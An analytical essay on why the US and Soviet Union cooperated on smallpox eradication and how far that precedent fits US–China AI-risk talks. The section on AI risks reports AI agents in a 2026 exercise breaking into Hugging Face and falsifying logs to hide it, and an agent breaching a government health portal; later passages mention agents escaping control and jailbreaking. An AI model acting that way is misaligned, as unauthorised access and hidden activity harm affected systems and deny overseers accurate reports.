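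Those who want to destroy the declared smallpox stocks argue that an accident could release the virus and that nobody needs it to respond to an outbreak. In 2010 a group of independent experts appointed by the WHO found no essential public health reason to keep it. Those who want to keep the stocks want live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests, and argue that destroying the declared stocks would not remove any hidden ones. Kathleen Sebelius, then the American health secretary, made this case in 2011, adding that scientists could now recreate the virus.

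Some evidence supports the concern about undeclared virus. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of live variola, probably from the 1950s, in a government laboratory near Washington, and staff destroyed them the following year under WHO supervision. The evidence for secret foreign stocks is weaker. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* mentions an informant's report that a Russian researcher might have given a strain to Iraq in 1990, but this was only a lead American intelligence was following.

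In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the remaining stocks should be destroyed, but put off discussing a date until 2014, when it again failed to agree on one. According to a briefing by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, the WHO's Executive Board discussed the issue again before the 2024 Assembly. The Board noted a new report on the stocks but did not order their destruction, and its members asked for regular inspections of both repositories. Such inspections cover the virus that the two countries have declared. Tucker and Zilinskas wrote in 2002 that the Russian military institutes were still closed to outside scientists.

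## Why the rivals cooperated: the explanations compared

Historians and economists give six main explanations for US–Soviet cooperation: the money both powers would save, the contest for the Third World (the poorer countries that each bloc courted), the freedom of technical officials, the neutrality of the WHO, the reach of American power, and the work of the countries where smallpox was endemic.

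Timing is a good test of these explanations. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958, but the United States did not commit itself until 1965, so a cause that was equally strong in both years cannot explain the change in the American position. Other diseases are a further test. The two powers formed no similar partnership against malaria, but American and Soviet scientists were already cooperating on polio in the 1950s.

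### Malaria and polio

The malaria campaign was also a worldwide WHO programme that relied on modern technology, but by Manela's account the Russians had no role in it and distrusted it as an American project.

Polio shows that cooperation was possible much earlier. According to an article on the history website Bunk, the American virologist Albert Sabin and his Soviet counterpart Mikhail Chumakov met in 1956, on visits that both governments had approved. Polio was rising in both countries. Sabin had developed a live oral vaccine, which promised to protect millions faster and more cheaply than Jonas Salk's older killed vaccine. He sent his virus strains to Chumakov, who made the vaccine and in 1959 tested it on 10 million children across the Soviet Union.

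Bunk partly credits the Lacy–Zarubin Agreement of 1958, which encouraged official exchanges in science and the arts. The agreement may have made the work easier but did not start it, since the two men had met two years earlier.

The polio trials took place during the same years that the American delegation said nothing about smallpox, so Cold War hostility alone cannot explain that silence. But the polio exchange required much less of the two governments. It needed no large international budget or agreement on who should lead, and it did not involve other countries whose loyalty both sides wanted. Both countries also had children with polio, whereas smallpox reached them only from abroad.

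### The savings from eradication

In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett makes the best case for shared interest. He treats eradication as an investment whose return is the money no longer spent on vaccination.

It follows that keeping a disease at a very low level forever is never the best policy if eradication is possible. A country that does this pays nearly as much each year as eradication would require, and can never stop. By 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union were both in this position, since they were still vaccinating even though they had no endemic smallpox.

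Barrett estimates that eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year in vaccination costs. At his discount rate of 3 per cent, a permanent saving of that size has a present value of about $5 billion. International spending on the campaign came to about $100 million, so the United States could have paid all of it and saved about fifty times what it spent.

Barrett puts the worldwide benefit of smallpox eradication at $1.35 billion a year and the return at about 450 to 1. He gave a ratio of about 90 to 1 in an earlier paper, *Global Disease Eradication*, and in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) he says only that it exceeded 400 to 1. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, a study of Guinea worm, gives a lower worldwide benefit for smallpox eradication of $1.07 billion a year. All of these figures make smallpox eradication an excellent investment.

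One popular statistic is more doubtful. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, writes that the United States recovers all its contributions every 26 days. The official history records American aid of $25 million, so recovering it in 26 days would require savings of about $350 million a year, the amount the Guinea worm study gives for all industrialised countries together. The 26-day figure may come from dividing the American contribution by the whole group's savings. If the United States saves $150 million a year, it recovers its aid in about two months.

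American officials in 1965 could make a similar calculation without these later estimates. They believed that routine vaccination cost the country $20 million a year, and in 1966 the WHO forecast that the campaign would need $48.5 million from abroad over ten years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a permanent saving of $20 million a year that began in ten years was worth nearly $500 million. The expected saving was therefore larger than the whole international bill even if the campaign had only a one in ten chance of success.

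However, this interest was almost as strong in 1958 as in 1965. The World Health Assembly had already said in 1958 that the world was spending more on control than eradication would cost. Growing air travel made importation a more pressing worry. Bhattacharya and Campani describe outbreaks in Britain, West Germany, Sweden, Poland and Canada in the 1960s that began with air travellers. In 1963 the Dutch delegate suggested using this fear to win support for the campaign. This may have helped persuade Washington, but the United States had feared imported smallpox since at least the New York outbreak of 1947.

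The malaria campaign also shows that expected savings did not determine American health aid. There was no malaria vaccine, so eradicating the disease would not have saved the United States the cost of vaccinating people at home. Yet by Manela's account, governments spent much more on malaria than on smallpox. Shared interest explains why smallpox eradication was worth supporting, but not when the United States chose to support it.

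### Who had a reason to pay

Eradication is a global public good, meaning every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. Economists expect countries to free ride on such goods by leaving the cost to others. Barrett combines this idea with a result from epidemiology to work out when eradication should succeed.

Suppose one case infects R₀ other people in a population without immunity. If a share p of the population is immune, one case infects only (1 − p)R₀ others, and the disease dies out when this number falls below one. The immune share must therefore reach at least 1 − 1/R₀. If R₀ were 5, the threshold would be 80 per cent. Every country has to reach its threshold, so the country that does least determines whether eradication succeeds.

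Some countries may gain enough from eliminating a disease at home to do so whatever other countries do. Barrett focuses more on diseases for which this is not true. Eliminating the disease may be worthwhile for each country only once all the others have done so, in which case governments need little more than assurance that the others will act. In a harder case, the last country would still rather not pay, even though the world as a whole would gain, because its incentive shrinks as its neighbours succeed and fewer infections reach it. Someone must then compel that country or pay it, and the WHO cannot compel it.

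Barrett argues that India had good reason to end smallpox but lacked the technical and managerial skill to do it alone. He estimates that India gained about as much from eradication as the United States, mainly through avoided infections, for an extra cost of only about $17 million. Ethiopia was probably a harder case, because it had the mild form of the disease and many other health problems, and foreign donors paid for much of the work there.

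The superpowers instead had to decide whether to help pay for other countries' campaigns. The simplest model of that decision is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Suppose, for illustration, that eradication is worth 10 to each power, contributing costs each of them 3, and the campaign succeeds only if both contribute. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Soviet one.

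| | Soviet Union contributes | Soviet Union does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States contributes** | 7, 7 | −3, 0 |
| **United States does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither power could do better by changing only its own choice. When both contribute, withdrawing would reduce a power's payoff from 7 to 0, and when neither does, contributing alone would reduce it from 0 to −3. Both would prefer the first outcome, but they can remain stuck in the second if they distrust each other. If a power thinks the other will contribute with probability p, its expected payoff from contributing is 7p − 3(1 − p). Not contributing yields 0, so it should contribute if p is more than 0.3.

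The model fits the smallpox campaign poorly because either power could have afforded the whole international cost, about $98 million over 13 years. Suppose instead that one power can achieve eradication by paying the full cost of 6 alone. It then gains 4, its benefit of 10 minus the cost, while the other gains 10 and pays nothing.

| | Soviet Union contributes | Soviet Union does not |
|---|---|---|
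| **United States contributes** | 7, 7 | 4, 10 |
| **United States does not** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

Joint contribution is no longer stable, since each power would do better by letting the other pay. But if one refuses, the other does better to pay, because it gets 4 instead of 0. The stable outcomes are now the two in which one power pays for everything. The danger is that both hold back for a while, each hoping the other will give in.

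The history before 1965 also counts against the assurance game. The Soviet Union offered vaccine in 1958 and kept giving it for years without American help, which a power in the first table would not do. It must have gained something from acting alone, such as fewer infected travellers or more goodwill. The United States did not need reassurance, because it could see the Soviet Union already contributing. If doubt about Soviet intentions had been the main obstacle, the United States could have joined in 1959.

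The second model fits the funding record better. Barrett cites Henderson's figure that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years. Barrett offers two reasons why the United States did not pay for eradication alone. First, it hoped that others would contribute and thought they should, since they would also benefit. Second, although nobody in American politics opposed eradication, the savings were spread so widely that no group had much reason to lobby for it. By contrast, the later polio eradication campaign had Rotary International, a network of service clubs that gave its own money and pressed governments for more.

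A student essay, Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, summarises this as a free-rider problem. Barrett, however, argues that free riding should not in theory have threatened the campaign, because the return was so high, yet the campaign "very nearly failed". The second table suggests how both can be true. A country may be willing to pay the full cost as a last resort and still spend years waiting for someone else to pay.

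Neither table accounts for the things the campaign needed that money could not buy. In 1967 only the Soviet Union could make enough vaccine, and each power had better access to some governments than to others. The United States therefore could not have run the whole campaign even if it had paid for all of it. To that extent the two powers needed each other, which gives some support to the assurance game.

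### Rivalry in the Third World

The most common political explanation is that the two powers cooperated because they were competing to impress the same newly independent governments, and each could gain standing by helping to rid their countries of smallpox. Manela considers this a paradox of the Cold War.

American officials understood the advantages of competing through an international body. In 1957 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said that the country would "get credit for practicing altruism instead of power politics", according to CSIS. The United States also stood to benefit commercially. AID required the campaigns it funded to use American-made equipment, and officials hoped healthier countries would buy more American goods.

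Rivalry is a more convincing explanation when changes in the American position are considered. Without them, it is suspect because it uses the same cause to explain opposite responses, American silence in 1958 and commitment in 1965. In 1958 the United States had its own worldwide health campaign and little reason to promote a Soviet one. By 1965 that campaign was failing, many more African countries had become independent, and Washington wanted a cheap way to repair a reputation damaged by the Vietnam War.

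On this reading, the two powers did not cooperate on malaria because each at first backed the campaign that would bring it the most credit. They joined efforts only when the American campaign faltered. Polio is an exception, since Sabin and Chumakov worked together without any contest over third countries. Rivalry could therefore lead to cooperation, but it was not necessary.

The budget vote of 1966 is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If the superpowers had mainly wanted to please poorer countries, they should have supported the full smallpox allocation those countries demanded. Instead, both argued for less. Manela writes that American diplomats were disconcerted when the developing countries won. The superpowers were evidently willing to spend only a little to compete for goodwill.

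CSIS also links the campaign to détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, but the dates do not fit well. The United States said nothing in 1959, the year Khrushchev visited, and joined in 1965, while it was sending troops to Vietnam. The WHO certified eradication as détente was collapsing. Better relations may have helped at times, but the cooperation did not begin with them or depend on them.

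### Technical officials and faith in science

Manela argues that the campaign succeeded partly because the Kremlin and the White House approved it and then showed hardly any sustained interest in it. This gave officials such as Henderson and Venediktov more freedom to settle problems according to what would work than diplomats had when negotiating over arms or borders. Manela concludes that historians should look inside governments, because health agencies made decisions of international importance outside the usual centres of foreign policy.

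These officials also shared what Manela, borrowing a term from the historian Odd Arne Westad, calls a "high modernist" outlook. Americans and Soviets disagreed about how to organise society, but they had similar ideas of modern medicine and believed that poorer countries should have it. Johnson appealed to this belief when he spoke of a struggle "not of man against man, but of man against nature", language that Soviet leaders knew well.

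The shared outlook had a harsher side, because eradication could not allow exceptions and staff had to overcome every local objection. In Afghanistan they persuaded or compelled practitioners to give up variolation, an older method that used material from smallpox patients and could cause the disease. In India some teams vaccinated people by force, sometimes in night raids. Manela considers such force unusual and finds no broad movement against vaccination. He also cites studies in which traditional beliefs did not predict resistance well. People more often distrusted vaccinators because they associated them with governments that imposed taxes and conscription.

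Faith in science cannot explain the timing, because both powers already had it in 1958. It was also at least as strong in the malaria campaign, which relied on DDT. The change came in expert opinion about which disease to attack. As Manela shows, American specialists who favoured smallpox had contacts in government who passed the idea to their superiors, but they still needed a political occasion to get a president's support.

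Scientific experts also disagreed among themselves about eradication. In 1965, the year of Johnson's pledge, the biologist René Dubos predicted that eradication programmes would end up as "a curiosity item on library shelves". Candau, himself a malaria specialist, feared another failure.

The officials were also involved in politics. Soviet authorities investigated Henderson before they accepted him, and he used both powers' embassies to pressure other governments. Manela finds evidence that Henderson wanted the Geneva post and manoeuvred for it, contrary to his own account that he was forced to go. The freedom of such officials is a good explanation for how the cooperation lasted after 1966, but a much weaker one for how it began.

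The polio exchange is probably the best example of cooperation led by scientists, because it grew out of a working relationship between two laboratories. But even Sabin and Chumakov needed government permission to travel. In both cases political leaders had to allow the work, even if they took little part in it afterwards.

### The WHO as neutral ground

CSIS treats the WHO as indispensable, and the official history ranks having an international organisation as the first reason for success. Men who had worked for the WHO wrote that history, but there are good arguments for their judgement. Eradication needed every country to take part, and many would not have admitted a purely American or Soviet campaign. The WHO could also take credit that, in Manela's view, neither superpower would have given the other.

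Manela adds that the WHO changed how officials thought about disease. Before such organisations existed, international health consisted mostly of quarantine treaties, which countries used to keep infection out. A permanent body with worldwide membership made it possible to propose eliminating infection at its source. The United Nations, the WHO's parent organisation, also gave the United States an occasion for its pledge by naming 1965 International Cooperation Year.

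The WHO's existence explains why the two countries did not cooperate before the Soviet Union returned to active membership in 1957, but not why they took so long afterwards. The World Health Assembly gave both powers a neutral place to work together in 1958 and 1959, but the United States did not use it. The WHO also ran the malaria campaign, which people still associated with the United States because of American funding. Neutral ground is useful only when both sides have something to do there, and in the smallpox campaign the Soviet Union had its vaccine to contribute.

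The argument about credit needs qualification too, because each power could get credit for the vaccine it gave directly. The WHO mattered more to the credit for eradication as a whole, which neither power could claim as its own achievement.

WHO leaders were less enthusiastic than this explanation suggests. Manela thinks Candau may have asked for $2.4 million in 1966 partly as a negotiating tactic, to show that if the United States wanted eradication, it would have to pay. When the richer countries complained, Candau offered to cut the smallpox money, and he may have been surprised to get the full amount. Manela therefore considers the WHO essential as a meeting place, but thinks its staff were sometimes an obstacle.

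The polio trials show that two countries could exchange strains and results directly. An international body mattered more for smallpox because the work had to take place in dozens of other countries, some of which distrusted one or both superpowers.

### American power

Reinhardt reads the campaign as an extension of American power and liberal reform, which puts the United States at the centre. This reading fits 1965 well. Johnson was expanding the government's role in health at home, and CSIS describes his foreign ambitions as a "Global Great Society", after his domestic programme.

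American power also explains much of what happened next, since a programme that had made little progress for seven years gained money and staff once the United States began to support it.

But Reinhardt's argument explains American participation better than cooperation. If the campaign was an instrument of American power, the Soviet Union had little reason to provide most of the campaign's donated vaccine. The malaria campaign, which had American money and leadership and no Soviet partner, fits the argument better. The United States also lost the 1966 budget vote, so its power over the smallpox programme had clear limits.

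Bhattacharya and Campani criticise Reinhardt for mentioning the Assembly's support in 1958 only briefly and ignoring the effects of the 1959 resolution. They think this selectiveness lets him present the later campaign as part of America's Cold War. The criticism is fair if his book is meant to explain eradication as a whole, but it matters less if he is explaining what Americans were trying to do. A review in the *Journal of American History*, which his publisher quotes, praises the book as a study "from the American perspective".

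### The endemic countries' share

Bhattacharya and Campani object to any history that credits the superpowers with most of the work. The spending figures support them. Foreign donors gave $98 million between 1967 and 1979, while the endemic countries spent $200 million, about two-thirds of the total. Most of the 150,000 health workers were also local.

Henderson acknowledged that the endemic countries had borne "the burden of expenditure", in a statement reproduced in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what smallpox can teach malaria programmes. He added that, with few exceptions, they spent little more than they had already been spending on smallpox control. Barrett counts only the extra cost of eradication, so he can leave most of their spending out of his calculation. But without that spending, the foreign aid would have achieved very little.

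Some countries had made progress before either superpower joined a worldwide campaign. Peru began vaccinating in 1950, after a call from the WHO's regional office for the Americas, and was free of endemic smallpox by 1955. Venezuela followed in 1956. Both later had cases imported from Brazil. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, reports that some 30 countries stopped transmission in the seven years after the Assembly's resolution. The dates in the official history imply a lower figure, 23 by the end of 1964.

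National governments acted for their own reasons. In 1956 Brazil's president, Juscelino Kubitschek, said that smallpox was under control and that malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases were more urgent. Two years later, after several neighbouring countries had backed the Assembly's call, he told Congress that eradication was both necessary and possible. The military government that seized power in 1964 wanted international recognition and launched a larger campaign, but it allowed only three medical officers and a statistician from the regional office to join. Argentina insisted on using its own liquid vaccine because it was cheaper than the freeze-dried kind.

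Bhattacharya and Campani attribute the timing to the evidence that national programmes had gathered by 1966, which helped WHO officials ask for more money. This explanation is plausible for the WHO's own plans but less convincing for Washington, since the American documents Manela quotes concern malaria, importation and the need for a gesture of cooperation. The endemic countries had their clearest influence in May 1966, when their votes secured the budget.

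Their account does not really explain why the superpowers cooperated, nor did they set out to explain it. Endemic countries did most of the work against malaria too, so those countries' work cannot explain why the two powers joined forces against smallpox but not malaria. But their account does leave less of the eradication to be explained by superpower cooperation, because the United States and the Soviet Union helped to complete a campaign that many countries were already carrying out.

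### Which explanations fit together

Shared interest and rivalry are compatible explanations because they concern different decisions. The expected savings made eradication worthwhile, but for years they had not persuaded the US government to act. It became interested in smallpox in 1965 because malaria eradication had failed and the United States needed prestige. The Soviet Union had both motives earlier, since it had a vaccine to offer and no successful American campaign to protect.

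The WHO and the technical officials matter more in explaining the years after 1966. Once both powers had agreed to contribute, the WHO let them do so without either appearing to follow the other, and officials dealt with faulty vaccine and disputed appointments before these became diplomatic problems. Rivalry and low political attention are compatible explanations, because leaders could enter the campaign for prestige and then lose interest in running it. If the campaign had been expensive or militarily important, they would probably have watched it more closely.

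Reinhardt's interpretation conflicts more seriously with the idea of a neutral WHO. American influence was strongest in West Africa and weakest in the Assembly, where each country had one vote. Neutrality therefore describes the arrangements in Geneva better than American power does, but the reverse is true of the bilateral campaign.

The hardest disagreement is about what would have happened without the superpowers. Manela thinks the programme could hardly have started without them, while Bhattacharya and Campani see a worldwide effort that was already well under way. China had succeeded without WHO help, but India relied on Soviet vaccine for most of the 1960s, and Ethiopia relied on foreign money in the 1970s. Many countries would probably have eliminated smallpox anyway, but eradication required every country to succeed, and the last ones were those that most needed outside help.

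## United States–China contacts on AI risk and the appeal to smallpox

The United States and China have discussed AI risk officially since 2023, first at an international summit and then in direct talks. By the end of 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had no joint programme. Writers often present smallpox eradication as a model for cooperation between rivals, though mostly for work on other diseases.

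### The risks at issue

AI agents are programs that can use computers and websites to carry out tasks with little supervision. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters for these details, adds that Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

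If an AI agent from one country accidentally shut down a hospital in the other, the second government might mistake the accident for an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, has also raised concerns about agents that nobody can control and about non-state groups gaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists both as possible subjects for the dialogue.

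### From Bletchley to the first direct talks

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China attended and joined the United States in signing a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would discuss AI directly.

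Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on technology. The two countries agreed more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding General Assembly resolution on AI that year.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific commitment the two governments had made on AI, but it covered only one kind of decision and had no means of verification. Three months later, China signed the final statement of the AI summit in Paris, but the United States did not.

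### The agreement of September 2026

The dialogue announced in 2026 grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns while preparing for a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

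The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese text.

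The clearest difference was the name. Washington called the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but Beijing called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its own announcement.

Sources disagree about which meeting was the first. Yeni Şafak describes the November talks as the first, but the White House's reference to the "next exchange" supports the Chinese view that the dialogue began in September. Neither account includes the 2024 Geneva talks, presumably because they took place under Biden and outside the trade negotiations.

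In both announcements, the passages that set up the channel do not define an incident or name the officials who would send a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

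Two specialists at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also told VOA what the channel might cover. Kyle Chan expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons. A deliberate attack would be much harder to report, since the government responsible would have little reason to admit it.

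Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the two countries might not be able to achieve much more than these limited results. He believed cooperation was harder because the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He still saw some value in talks that helped each government understand the risks.

The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether the bilateral dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He called the talks an important pathway but said that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

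### What the November meetings produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The speech was more specific than the September announcements, which had promised only an exchange of views and a channel.

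Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the two sides announced no major breakthrough.

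Bessent made the most concrete claim the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, carries his remarks. If both governments meant this, it would extend the 2024 nuclear commitment to many other decisions.

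No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control in general but not limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out that Washington has also not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might approve a whole operation or have to confirm every strike. The governments have published neither rules nor a way to check compliance, so Bessent's remarks are better evidence of a shared attitude than of an agreement that could constrain either army.

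The dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave its date as the 27th of the month and said that officials were preparing it within the trade talks. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue address what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published any result by early December, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned.

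The two countries continued to compete over computer chips throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department issued new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In a CNBC interview, Bessent said this competition would not affect the military understanding. He also called Chinese AI models dangerous and described the American lead as the best defence against them.

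The same senior officials therefore negotiate with China on AI safety and on trade while their government tries to slow China's progress in AI. This gives the two sides regular access to each other, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips can disrupt the AI dialogue. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi were due to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

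### Calls for restraint

Some of the pressure for an international agreement has come from the companies that build the most advanced models. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. It could not bring about global cooperation alone, because that would need governments, including China's.

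On 26 September, the day after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to The Straits Times, he was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he called for care with what he described as its bad elements.

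His remarks after the summit were more accommodating. In *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not explain them. He seems to accept limited safety measures as long as they do not slow American companies, which would allow an incident channel but not the coordinated pace that Amodei wanted.

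Prominent Chinese specialists were also reluctant to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published further essays urging caution, and several Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong that week. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports the discussion. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and thought restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

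Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. He distrusted appeals from powerful people with a stake in the industry. The experts at the forum nevertheless favoured working with the United States on safety risks. Compulsory reporting within China would also meet one of the conditions that Triolo considers necessary for the incident channel. The two countries therefore have some common ground on reporting accidents, but much less on the pace of development.

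### Which kinds of safety research rivals could share

Officials who want to go beyond talks have to decide what they can safely work on with a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, argues that the danger depends on the area of research, because some safety work reveals far more sensitive information, or does far more to advance AI capabilities, than other work does. Some critics instead regard any cooperation with a rival on AI as a threat to national security.

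It judges each area by its risks. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, for example if a method for making a model safer also made it more powerful. The research could also expose sensitive information about models, computer systems or national weaknesses, or give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in software that both sides will use.

On these criteria, the paper finds that two areas may be suitable. One is verification, or developing ways to check that another party is keeping its commitments on AI. A country has little reason to trust a checking device that its rival designed alone, so developing it together has a practical advantage. The other is shared protocols, or agreed procedures for handling AI systems safely. Experts can discuss these in general terms without handing over a model or explaining how they trained it.

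The paper is more cautious about joint evaluations and shared research infrastructure. Joint evaluations are difficult because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires knowledge of such weapons, and the results show what the model can do. Shared infrastructure may bring a rival's researchers into contact with equipment or software that a government wants to protect.

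Bessent's agenda falls partly on each side of this division. Exchanging methods for testing models before release could mean comparing procedures, which is close to the shared protocols the paper favours. Exchanging the tests themselves, or the results for particular models, would be riskier.

The incident channel raises a similar problem. A useful warning might have to explain how an agent escaped, which could reveal a weakness that the other country could exploit. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

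The paper's criteria identify areas where cooperation would be less dangerous, but they cannot show that governments will want to cooperate. Neither government has announced joint research on verification, although the military understanding that Bessent described would need some form of verification to be credible.

### Who uses smallpox as a precedent

The best-known recent appeal to the smallpox campaign concerned COVID-19. Writing for Brookings in 2020, Haynes and Li argued that since the United States had worked with the Soviet Union against smallpox, it could work with China on distributing vaccines. The precedent was fairly close, since both cases involved vaccinating people against an infectious disease.

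A Chinese study translated by CSIS also uses the campaign as a precedent. Most other writers who draw lessons from smallpox, such as Barrett, apply them to other diseases.

Very little serious published work applies the smallpox case to AI. People who discuss AI cooperation usually choose other comparisons. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the incident channel to a nuclear hotline, and Gong used civil aviation. Bessent's historical example in his November speech was the first American trading voyage to China, in 1784.

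## How far the smallpox case applies to AI risk

Writers on AI may seldom mention smallpox because the eradication campaign resembles only part of what the United States and China could do together. The two governments could cooperate on joint defence, which protects people from harmful AI systems and from people who misuse AI, by reporting incidents, repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping other countries to do the same. They could also agree to limits on development, which would restrict the AI systems they build themselves.

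Joint defence against AI risks resembles vaccination, because protection in one country also reduces the danger to others. Limits on AI development require each side to give up something it could use against the other, as arms control does but the smallpox campaign did not.

### The conditions compared

Eight conditions made cooperation on smallpox easier. Joint defence against AI risks meets some of them at least partly, but limits on AI development meet none.

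| Condition | Joint defence | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| A common enemy from which openly neither side gained | Partly holds | Fails |
| A proven remedy | Partly holds | Fails |
| A measurable end point of zero cases | Fails | Fails |
| Low cost | Holds | Fails |
| A division of labour that exposed few secrets | Partly holds | Fails |
| Work mostly in third countries | Partly holds | Fails |
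| Little attention from leaders | Partly holds | Fails |
| A trusted neutral body | Fails | Fails |

Both superpowers could call for the end of smallpox without openly giving anything up, although the Soviet military secretly wanted the virus as a weapon. AI also gives the United States and China some common enemies, such as terrorists looking for a pathogen and AI agents that escape their developers' control. But those agents may come from American or Chinese companies, so reporting one can mean admitting a failure at home. Limits on AI development are even harder to agree on, because both governments want more of the technology.

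By 1958 smallpox vaccination was 162 years old and had already ended the disease in many countries. Nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. In their 2025 paper on safety research between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues write that trained models are still vulnerable to "jailbreaking" (tricks that make them ignore their rules) and that mathematical proofs of safety are not yet adequate for language models. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that developers still lacked reliable control a year later. Software repair works better because a patch can close a known flaw, but someone has to find the flaw and users have to install the patch.

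The smallpox campaign could end when there were no more cases, but work on AI risk has no such endpoint because developers keep releasing new systems with new flaws. Governments do not share a definition of an AI incident, and the existing public databases rely on news articles. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean that AI had become safer or that companies had become more secretive. Barrett's economic argument for eradication does not apply either, because defence against AI would have to continue for as long as people used it.

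Foreign donors spent about $98 million on smallpox eradication over 13 years, whereas CSIS puts spending on the polio campaign, which began in 1988 and is still unfinished, at more than $18 billion. Two such rich countries should be able to afford joint defence against AI, since an incident channel mainly needs trained staff and secure communications. Limits on development might also be cheap to administer, but they could mean giving up enormous profits and military advantages. Trump has said he would not accept rules that required such sacrifices.

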